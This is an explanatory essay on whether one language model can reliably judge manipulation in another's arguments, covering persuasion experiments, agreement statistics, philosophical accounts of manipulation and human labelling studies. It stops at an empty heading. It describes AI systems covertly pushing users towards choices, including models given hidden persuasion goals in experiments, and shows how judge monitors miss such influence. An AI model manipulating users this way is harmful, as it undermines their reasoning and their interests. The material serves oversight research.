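# Can one AI model reliably judge whether another model's argument is manipulative?

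## The question and its terms

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and current ones can answer questions, hold a conversation and argue for almost any position. Developers and researchers also use language models to assess text written by a person or another model, for example by asking whether an answer is correct. A model used this way is called a judge model, or judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It is harder for a judge to determine whether an argument manipulates the person it addresses or merely persuades them.

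Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. It includes a doctor explaining a test result and a swindler inventing a deadline. Rational persuasion gives the listener reasons and evidence to examine. Manipulation, in a common working sense, bypasses or impairs the listener's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) makes roughly this distinction, and counts both misrepresenting the facts and exploiting someone's biases as manipulation. Philosophers have rival definitions, which lead to different verdicts in hard cases. The persuader is the model or person whose argument the judge assesses.

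### Why people hand the question to a model

Models have become better at persuasion than people who do it for a living, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, with analysis plans fixed before data collection. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who might be a person or a model, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models shifted it 4.6 points further than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, a model increased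 charity donations by about 21 pence out of each £1 bonus, while professional canvassers increased them by under 7 pence. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team asked again five to ten months later.

None of this shows that the models manipulated anyone. The researchers had told them to persuade by providing information, and the amount of information seems to explain most of their advantage. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the team limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. However, listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If misrepresentation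 is one way of manipulating people, then a polite, fact-filled reply that looks like rational persuasion may be honest argument or manipulation, and the listener is badly placed to know which.

Other people cannot read it all for them either. ChatGPT alone was handling more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025 (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). Reading them all would take about 870,000 people, each reading one message every ten seconds for eight hours a day. The user base has kept growing since (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Most users also would not want a stranger reading their chats. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often conversations with the assistant Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or values. They had a model rate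 1.5 million conversations and worked from its ratings and summaries.

The question is part of a wider research problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check, either because there is too much of it or because the system is better at the task than they are. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys the proposed methods, which include training on feedback that a model generates from written principles, checking a model's reasoning step by step, and splitting a hard evaluation into pieces that people can manage. Other methods set models against each other. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Several of these methods would be undermined by a judge that cannot tell a sound argument from a manipulative one. The methods are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension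 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

### How a judge model reaches a verdict

In an invented example, a savings company's chatbot tells a customer that most people her age have already moved their money, that the offer closes on Friday, and that her children will suffer if she waits.

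The designer of the judge first decides how much text to give it. That could be the last message or the whole conversation, perhaps with the chatbot's instructions as well. A judge that sees only the message can't tell whether an offer really closes on Friday. The designer then writes the criterion, usually called a rubric, which defines what to look for. The rubric might define manipulation in a paragraph and leave the rest to the judge, or it might list manipulative cues, which are features of a text that people take as signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. Akbulut and colleagues used a list of eight cues that experts had defined. The designer may also add a few correctly labeled examples. These help most where the definition is vague, but they also make the judge's verdicts reflect the designer's own view of borderline cases.

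The judge returns a label or a score, often with a short explanation. Small details of the request can affect the result, so careful designers ask more than once. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on grading answers to factual questions. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a reference answer under two prompts that presented them in different orders, and gave 0, 2 or 4 points each time. The researchers rescaled the two scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them to partly cancel any bias towards whatever came first. If the judge returns a score, someone must also choose the cut-off above which a text counts as manipulative. A lower cut-off catches more manipulation but wrongly flags more texts.

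The last step is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators independently grade each of 1,994 answers, the same task the judges did, and then compared the two sets of scores. Their task was easier than judging manipulation, though, because both judges and annotators were given a correct answer. Nobody can supply a correct answer for whether the savings message is manipulative, so human labels have to serve as the reference, and any weakness in those labels weakens the test.

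### Cues, manipulation and effect

People who ask whether a message is manipulative may be asking about its cues, the argument as a whole, or its effect on the listener, and the answers can differ for the same message.

The savings message uses urgency, guilt and pressure to do as others do, and a judge can find those cues in the words. It is less clear whether the message is manipulative all things considered. If the offer does close on Friday and delay really would cost the children money, the chatbot has given a blunt but fair warning. A calm paragraph with an invented interest rate would be manipulative without any pressure, and a judge that went by tone would let it through. A judge also can't tell from the text whether the message changed the customer's mind, because the text is the same whether she moves her savings or closes the window.

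Researchers call the rate at which a model produces manipulative cues its propensity, and the extent to which its messages change what people believe or do its efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Their efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those caused by good reasons, so a high score does not by itself mean that anyone was manipulated. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, because they analyzed single transcripts, which often do not reveal what the user went on to do.

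Different users of a verdict need different answers. A developer testing a model before release can directly observe manipulative cues in its output. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Counting cues cannot establish either. Good results on cue-spotting are therefore weak evidence that a judge can do the other two jobs.

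### Counting errors and agreement

Suppose a human labeller and a judge read the same 100 arguments. Each flags 20 as manipulative, and 12 of the 20 are the same.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Human does not flag | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

We assume for now that the human's labels are correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulative, here 12 of the judge's 20 flags, or 60%. Recall is the share of manipulative items that the judge flags, here 12 of 20, also 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the judge flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

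Precision and recall can differ widely. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a model to identify those in which users were mainly expressing themselves, rather than asking for something or getting a task done. Against 194 hand-labelled conversations, the model's recall for this category was 0.78 and its precision 0.35, meaning that it found most of the conversations in the category but about two in three of its flags were wrong.

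Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is in the material. If the judge from the table reviewed 10,000 conversations of which only 100 were manipulative, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch 60 of the 100 and wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900. Its precision would drop from 60% to under 6%.

All these figures assume that the human is right. When that is in doubt, or when the comparison is between two humans, researchers measure agreement. In the table the raters agree on 12 flags and 72 non-flags, 84 items out of 100, which sounds impressive. Much of it would have happened anyway. Two people who each flagged 20 arguments at random would both flag an item 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass over it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and so would agree on 68% of items by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

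$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A lazy judge that never flagged anything would agree with this human on 80% of items and score exactly 0. On a scale that Han and colleagues and many others use, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these bands are only conventions, and kappa shifts with the base rate too. Had each rater flagged 50 of the 100 arguments, the same 84% agreement would have given 0.68. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to incomplete sets of labels, and to graded scales on which a near miss should count for less than a wild one.

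Many studies instead report correlation, which is a weaker test. It shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that is consistently too harsh can easily pass. Han and colleagues describe a judge whose scores correlate with the human ones at 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Of their 54 judges, 36 reached their correlation threshold, and 27 of those also matched the level of agreement among the annotators, an average kappa of 0.80.

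### Reliability and validity

A trustworthy judge must be reliable, meaning it gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and valid, meaning its verdict is right. Usage varies, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy as part of reliability, along with properties such as whether a verdict flips when two candidate texts swap places. Reliability is easier to test than validity because testing it requires no human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accordingly checks whether a judge is consistent across differently worded prompts before comparing it with people.

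A judge can pass that check and still be unreliable, just as a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed how much was being claimed, in a direction human annotators confirmed, so the verdict should have changed. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts held under the harmless edits 94.5% of the time but moved under the meaningful ones only 31.9% of the time. The judges were worse at detecting that a claim had become more emphatic, for instance through a dropped hedge or an added "substantially", than at detecting that it now covered more cases. Chen and colleagues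 did not test persuasive writing, but dropping hedges is an obvious way to make a weak case sound strong, so the result is worrying for anyone judging arguments.

Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models in which a judge was supposed to count false assertions. The judge was instead asked to find any statement that contradicted the facts, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake was blamed for it. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the same way, because the question itself was flawed. A judge of manipulation could make a similar mistake by flagging a message that quotes a guilt trip to warn someone about it.

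Agreement with human labels is the usual evidence that a judge is valid, but a judge can achieve some of that agreement without assessing what the labels describe. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only surface features of the text could reproduce between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public test sets. Annotators could at least compare each edited claim with its original and say whether the edit made it stronger. But for the savings message, the right verdict depends on what counts as manipulation and on facts about the offer, the company and the customer that may not appear in the text.

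## What makes an argument manipulative, and how much of it shows in the text

An assistant on an investment site tells a user that a fund "returned 25% last year", that most people her age have switched to it, and that the offer closes on Friday. All three claims may be true. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a message manipulative, and most of their answers depend on something outside the message.

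Whether a message is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is morally wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into saying where she has hidden a bomb. The interrogator seems justified, but he still seems to be manipulating her. Similarly, an argument that uses invented infection figures to frighten someone into getting vaccinated is manipulative even though it serves a good cause, and a judge model should label it that way.

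### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits an imaginary subliminal advert that makes people buy a drink without thinking very well, but it fits ordinary life less well. Noggle lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and peer pressure, and points out that none of them completely stops the target from deliberating. The fund message doesn't either, since the user is persuaded by comparing 25% with what her savings account pays.

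A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as bypassing reason, which makes far too much count as manipulation. Noggle mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule ("how would you feel if someone did that to you?") and dressing up for a job interview. One could call such appeals rational on the ground that emotions can be good guides, but that requires deciding which emotional appeals are rational, which is nearly the question the definition was supposed to answer.

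Some philosophers still think manipulation is opposed to reason, but no longer that it must bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator turns the target's own reasoning against her, which fits the fund case better than any account in which the target isn't reasoning. Noggle cautions that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral ones, prudential ones and those the person merely believes she has, and that whether an influence counts as manipulative can depend on which kind matters.

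Trickery accounts are more specific. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of it. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the model case because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The fund message is also trickery if the Friday deadline is invented. If the 25% figure is true but untypical, the message may still draw too much attention to one good year.

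Philosophers who accept this much still disagree about whose ideals count. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator must be trying to induce something he himself regards as faulty. Others use an objective standard. An assistant might repeat a wrong return figure from its company's database, with no sign in the system that the figure is wrong. The same message then gives the user a false belief by the objective standard but is not an attempted trick by Noggle's.

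Nagging is the standard counterexample to accounts that define manipulation as trickery. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times wears down the parent's resistance without creating any false beliefs. Defining manipulation as pressure seems to explain this case better. In one of the earliest philosophical treatments, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the peace. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced the patient, and Faden and her co-authors place manipulation between the two. But a pressure account misses pure misdirection, because a conjuror or a con artist may apply no pressure at all. Noggle notes that most people who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

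A judge can often detect pressure from the text alone, but deadlines are harder to assess. An assistant might tell a user that she has until Friday to buy. If that is because the tax year ends on Friday, the assistant is reporting a deadline that nobody set to make her buy. If the company chose Friday to stop customers from shopping around, the same statement puts pressure on her.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 account accepts either trickery or pressure as manipulation, so it covers more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle suggested that both induce mistakes, trickery by producing a faulty mental state and pressure by getting people to act against their own better judgement. Other philosophers think the search for a definition is hopeless. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with features such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency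 and having effects the target does not want. On his view, none of these features is essential, each comes in degrees, and no clear boundary separates manipulation from other influence. If Cohen is right, a judge that gives a graded score would represent the concept more faithfully than one that must answer yes or no.

Anne Barnhill's more practical suggestion is to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. A rubric that lists cues, like the one from Akbulut and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It replaces a general verdict with questions that are easier to answer.

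### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account in *Online Manipulation* (2019) has probably done the most to shape work on technology. They define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The target is unaware of the influence, or it defeats assumptions she can usually rely on. A person who knows that someone wants something from her can take that into account when she decides. Hidden influence prevents this, which is why, in their view, people who find out later feel like puppets.

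Two stories about martinis show how the account works. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends tempt you with the finest ones. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, however bad the result, because your friends do it openly. In the second, other friends know you worry about your weight, and they quietly share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you're likely to see them, so you decide to stay sober. These friends have manipulated you, even though everything you read was true and you made the better decision.

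Susser and colleagues' discussion of cigarette packets is even more useful for thinking about judges. Most people who see a gruesome health warning understand roughly why it is there and how it is meant to work. Suppose they later learn that the alcohol industry bribed officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink. The warnings' words and images would be the same as before, but Susser and colleagues say the public would rightly feel manipulated.

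The line about people the user's age resembles another case from Susser and colleagues, in which Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, hoping to persuade the other 10% to pay. They call this "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state conveyed the information, because the statement was true but its purpose may have been hidden. In the fund case, a large notice at the top of the page saying "we earn commission on this product" might make the influence open. If the assistant has instead introduced itself as a neutral adviser, the line about people the user's age is part of a hidden sales effort. A judge that reads only the message can't distinguish these cases.

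Open guilt trips are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses an example from Barnhill in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who knows she is the target of a guilt trip has either met an incentive she cannot resist, which is coercion, or given in to bad reasons, which is her own choice. This answer is consistent, but it excludes nagging, peer pressure and blatant emotional blackmail, which most speakers would call manipulative. A judge that used this definition would have to classify a message as not manipulative if its emotional pressure was obvious.

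Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. A car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car. If she sees through him, the influence is no longer hidden, so by this definition he hasn't manipulated her, even though his behavior is the same either way. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation requires success. They compare it to deceiving, which requires that someone ends up with a false belief, rather than to lying, which doesn't. Because success is hard to establish, they write mostly about "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. That notion is more usable for a judge, which has the attempt to examine but rarely has evidence of the result.

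### Careless influence

In Klenk's own proposal, whether an influence is manipulative depends only on the influencer. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person the reasons they may have for going along. The method can be open or secret. The father in the New York example manipulates his daughter if he made her feel guilty because guilt works, and would have done so even if it revealed nothing about the trip.

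This gives a counterfactual test, which Klenk applies to push notifications from the meditation app Headspace. The notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to keep people using the app even if they didn't show users reasons to meditate. Similarly, suppose a company uses the line "returned 25% last year" because it beat six other lines in a test, and would have used whichever line won. The company has manipulated the user with a true and relevant fact, while a company that chose the same figure to help people compare funds has not.

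Klenk accepts that his definition makes a great deal of ordinary selling manipulative, because he does not think manipulation is always bad. That is defensible as philosophy, but a judge that applied the definition would flag most adverts, and its flags would be useless as warnings. A harder case is a salesman who gives every customer complete and balanced information only because he has noticed that it sells best, and who would lie if lies sold better. He is manipulative by Klenk's definition, even though his customers have everything they need to choose well.

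The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are an example of this gap. Their models supplied facts in order to persuade. Klenk would want to know whether a model also selected facts because they were good reasons, and a transcript doesn't show that.

### Influence against the listener's interests

Barnhill's 2014 definition adds a condition about the target's self-interest to the trickery view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in the present context. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this definition as the trickery view with a slight modification. The self-interest condition explains why some small deceptions seem innocent. For example, a friend who persuades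 a nervous candidate to feel slightly more confident before an interview than the evidence supports is probably acting in his interest.

Manipulation for someone's own good is an obvious problem for this view. Harrison (2015), in *Manipulation*, a review of the collection in which Barnhill's chapter appeared, reports Barnhill's example of a nurse who flirts with a patient to get him to take medicine that is good for him. Barnhill replies that the mechanism is still not ideal. As Harrison puts it, it isn't in the patient's interest to be someone who needs flirting with before he will take a pill. This reply lets Barnhill still count the flirting as manipulation, but it weakens her definition. If being open to a bad kind of influence is already against one's interests, nearly all trickery meets the interest condition, and the condition rules out very little.

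Harrison raises a different objection, that a manipulator sometimes changes the target's circumstances so that the sensible response is the one the manipulator wanted. Barnhill calls this "manipulation via an ideal response" and sets it aside. For example, a company might withdraw an offer on Friday in order to hurry people. The deadline is real, and hurrying is a reasonable reaction to it.

The interest condition also makes the verdict depend on the user's finances. Moving money into a volatile fund might suit a thirty-year-old who won't touch it for decades but be a disaster for someone who needs it for rent in March, even if the assistant sent both of them the same three sentences.

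### Accounts written for AI, and the legal test

Philosophers built these accounts mostly around human manipulators. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) concentrate on systems that manipulate people without anyone having wanted them to. A system trained to imitate human writing, for example, may pick up manipulative habits from it. They organise the possible definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and different definitions require different combinations of these. For the fund, the questions are whether the assistant's training rewarded it for getting people to switch, whether it acts in order to make them switch, whether users can tell, and whether they end up worse off. Only the question about covertness depends much on the wording, and even that can't be settled from the wording alone.

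El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) start instead from the mechanisms by which a model influences people. They treat manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and autonomy, whether by misrepresentation or by exploiting biases. Akbulut and colleagues base their tests on this work and distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for herself, and by their definition every act of manipulation causes it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation works and the resulting belief or action is bad for her.

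If the Friday deadline is fake and the user ignores the message, then on this account she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. If she switches and the fund does well, she again suffers no outcome harm, at least financially. This is why a developer would want to test the process even when the outcome is harmless. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy for outcome harm.

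Both proxies are imprecise. In one experimental condition, the model had a covert goal of pushing participants towards a particular choice, but was also instructed not to deceive them or invent misinformation. On the hidden-influence account, the covert goal might be enough to make the whole conversation manipulative even if the model never used a cue, in which case counting cues would miss the manipulation.

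Other researchers who test models also include covertness in the definition. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) define persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone through communication, and manipulation as persuasion that covertly exploits the other party's reasoning. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the father's guilt trip, which many cue lists would catch. The three researchers also observe that studies differ in what they treat as persuasion. Two judges could therefore both report rates of "manipulation" while counting different things.

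European law has a much stricter test. Article 5 of the AI Act covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, and the version adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The article requires actual or likely significant harm. It also requires that the technique materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, whether as its objective or only as its effect.

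A fake deadline that costs someone the fee on a small transfer is trickery and causes process harm, but it would hardly fall under Article 5. The same deadline might fall under it if it were sent to a confused pensioner with her life savings at stake. Akbulut and colleagues set their threshold lower. One reason is ethical, since researchers may not inflict significant harm on participants to see whether a model can cause it. They also argue that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society.

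### Whether a model without intentions can manipulate

Many of these definitions mention the manipulator's intent. Susser and colleagues require it, arguing that people expect the natural world to influence them in ways they don't notice, but don't expect other people to meddle. If an assistant has no intentions, on a strict reading it can't manipulate anyone, and a judge that flags it as manipulative is making a category mistake.

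Noggle's version of the problem involves an algorithm that tries different website designs and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying. Nobody programs it to mislead people. It might keep the phrase "offer closes on Friday" because more people clicked when the phrase was there, without any understanding that it refers to a day.

One reply is that the people behind the algorithm are the manipulators. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) suggests that someone who complains about a manipulative algorithm may be speaking loosely about the engineers or the company. This reply works if a manager asked for fake urgency, but it works less well for the cases that interest Carroll and colleagues, in which the designers neither intended nor foresaw the behaviour. Noggle mentions a weaker version, on which a system manipulates if its designers did not take enough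 care to prevent it. Whether the fund message is manipulative would then depend on how carefully the company developed the system.

Other accounts don't require intent. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in the chapter *Online manipulation*, point out that almost every account comes in two versions. A hidden-influence account, for example, can require that someone intended to hide the influence, or only that the target stays unaware of something important about it. The second version applies easily to machines. Allen Wood went further. As Harrison describes his account, manipulation is something that happens to a person's freedom and needs no manipulator. Marcia Baron objects that coercion without a coercer is just force. Harrison adds that being made to cross the road by a barking dog is unlike being made to cross it by a person's threats, even if one's freedom shrinks by the same amount. The objection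 has some weight if the word "manipulation" is meant to assign blame, but less if it is meant to protect the user.

Human cases also suggest that manipulation does not require a fully formed plan. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form the intentions that some theories require. Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

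The idea of manipulation as carelessness seems to fit machines even better, since a system that has no concern for users' reasons is careless by default. Klenk even suggests that machines may be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines can't grasp causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. That argument is too broad, because it implies that a model manipulates its user even when it explains a tax form correctly. Its factual premise was also easier to hold in 2022 than it is now, when models routinely give reasons and respond to objections, although producing good reasons is not the same as aiming to reveal them to the user.

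Carroll and colleagues' answer is probably the most workable. They ask whether the system acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change the user intentionally and covertly. A tester can judge this from patterns of behaviour, without a theory of machine consciousness. The evidence isn't in any single message, but unlike someone judging a salesman, the tester can read the assistant's instructions and rerun the conversation with different facts. If the instructions say that the offer stays open all year and the assistant still says that it closes on Friday, the claim does not serve to inform the user. If the assistant mentions a three-year record when it is good and omits it when it is bad, that is evidence that it is presenting facts selectively.

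### Fitting emotions and misleading truths

Judges that go by tone will mistake some appropriate emotional messages for manipulation. A user who describes crushing chest pain should probably feel some alarm, and an assistant that tells him in capital letters to call an ambulance is not manipulating him. Noggle similarly argues that it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about what she plans to do if it is seriously immoral. On a trickery account, the test is whether the emotion suits the situation, so a judge needs a view about the situation to apply it. For the fund user, some anxiety about Friday is appropriate if the date is real and the offer is good, but not if a new "last chance" appears every week.

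In Barnhill's story, the father sincerely believes that his daughter should feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. By Noggle's 1996 standard, he is not manipulating her, because he is not trying to give her an emotion that he considers faulty. By an objective standard, he is manipulating her if the guilt really is excessive. Two people who agree on all the facts and accept the trickery account could therefore still label his words differently, depending on which standard they use.

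True statements cause the opposite mistake, because they tend not to look manipulative. Suppose the fund lost 40% in the year before its good one. Someone who put in £100 at the start had £60 after one year and £75 after two, so she lost a quarter of her money in a fund that "returned 25% last year". The figure is correct, and a fact-checker would pass it. The line about people the user's age could also be true but unhelpful, for example if the company moved most of them into the fund automatically when it closed an older one.

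Even a complete set of facts can steer people. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a doctor says it has a 90% survival rate than when the doctor says it has a 10% fatality rate, though the two descriptions contain the same information. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber told drivers who tried to log off its ride-hailing app that they were only $10 away from earning $330. The arithmetic may have been correct, but the $330 target was arbitrary, and the message worked on people's attachment to goals.

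Omission can be manipulative even though every short message, including the fund message, has to leave things out. Noggle makes a parallel point about framing. Passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the need to leave things out doesn't excuse a writer who chooses what to omit in order to steer the reader. But judging whether the fund message's writer did this requires knowing why they left things out, and the message doesn't contain that information.

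Still, the text does give some hints. A judge with a little knowledge of investing can detect that the message gives only one year's return and leaves out the longer record, the fees and any mention of risk. The text is enough to support a finding that the message omits what a buyer would need, but the judge could not find that it conceals a 40% loss unless somebody supplied the fund's history.

### What a judge would need to know

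| Fact missing from the fund message | Where it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Whether the offer closes on Friday, and who chose the date | Trickery, pressure, the mechanism-based account |
| What the message leaves out, such as earlier losses or fees | Trickery, influence against interests, the mechanism-based account |
| Who profits, and why the assistant used these lines | Hidden influence, careless influence |
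| What the user knows about the fund and the seller | Hidden influence, Article 5 |
| What the user does next, and what it costs her | Outcome harm, Article 5, manipulation as a success |

The text of the fund message alone is not enough to apply any of the accounts in full. The pressure account comes closest, because threats, nagging and appeals to guilt usually appear in the text. A rubric that only lists techniques to look for also needs little context, which is much of its appeal. But on any of the philosophical accounts, it will miss some manipulation and also flag messages that are not manipulative, such as the ambulance message and the honest deadline.

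A judge needs reference material to identify trickery or to apply the misrepresentation half of the mechanism-based account. With the terms of the offer and the fund's full record, it could check the deadline and compute the two-year loss. Supplying such material is the most promising use of effort, because a developer often has these documents and could include them. To identify hidden or careless influence, the judge needs evidence about purpose, such as the assistant's instructions, its commercial arrangements and its behaviour when the facts change. Barnhill's account also requires information about the user's circumstances. Outcome harm, and in most cases Article 5, require information about what happened to real people or a defensible forecast of it, which careful reading cannot replace.

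It is easier to show from the text that an argument is manipulative than to show that it is not. If the assistant wrote on Monday that the offer closes on Friday and on the following Monday that it closes "this Friday", the conversation is strong evidence of a false deadline. A judge also needs little beyond the text when a message contradicts itself, contains wrong sums or threatens the reader. But even calm, accurate wording cannot show that nothing important is missing or that the apparent purpose is the real one. A judge that has only the message should be able to answer "cannot tell", but many rubrics demand a yes or a no. Human labellers who read the same message lack the same information and have to guess about the deadline, the seller and the user.

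## How far people agree when they label manipulation

People who label the same conversation separately usually agree on whether it is manipulative. But in the two largest studies, three people labeled each dialogue, and one disagreed with the other two on 27% of the dialogues in one study and 33% in the other.

### Films, web videos and reality television

For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts and replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2". Manipulation is fairly rare in dialogue, so they first searched the scripts for 175 phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and trained a small classifier to find more candidates. Seventeen college students then labelled the dialogues, with three students answering yes or no to whether each one contained mental manipulation. Wang and colleagues define this roughly as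 using language to change or control someone's state of mind for the manipulator's own benefit.

Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.596. All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, so on average two of them agreed about 82% of the time. These figures cover only the dialogues that passed a quality review. The students had read 4,876, and agreement on the full set may have been lower.

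Manipulation should be harder to label in real speech than in film dialogue, because scriptwriters usually want the audience to notice what a character is up to. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 short dialogues from automatic transcripts of web videos, with hesitations and interruptions left in. They kept Wang and colleagues' definition but chose labellers more strictly. Applicants had to complete training and then get at least 85% right on 100 of the film dialogues that the earlier students had labelled unanimously. The twelve people who qualified had a kappa of 0.52, and all three labellers assigned to a dialogue agreed in 67% of cases.

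So agreement was no higher with the entrance test than in the film study, though the harder material may have hidden some benefit. The test also consisted of easy cases, and people who recognise every blatant example can still disagree about borderline ones.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 conversations among three or more contestants on the reality show *Survivor*. Five undergraduates labelled each one after training, with a manual of definitions to consult. Their kappa was only 0.429, but they had to identify the type of manipulation as well as whether it was present. The kappa covers twelve labels, eleven manipulation techniques and "non-manipulative", and the students could choose several at once. Two students who both saw manipulation, but called it "accusation" and "shaming", would count as disagreeing.

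Among the manipulation tactics, the students agreed most about displays of anger, where an average of 2.8 out of five chose the same label, and about persuasion or seduction (2.6). They agreed least about feigned innocence and accusation (both 1.8) and denial (1.9). Each average is based on about ten dialogues, so the exact ranking means little. Even on "non-manipulative", an average of only three out of five students agreed.

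The students' impressions were almost the opposite. They said that feigned innocence was one of the easier techniques to spot and that anger was particularly hard to judge without hearing a voice. Evidently, people can find a label easy to apply and still disagree about where it applies. The students also confused intimidation with rationalisation, because a threat can look like an attempt to give reasons. In one exchange they found hard, a contestant asks, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" That could be a threat or exasperation, depending on the tone of voice.

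### Chatbot conversations

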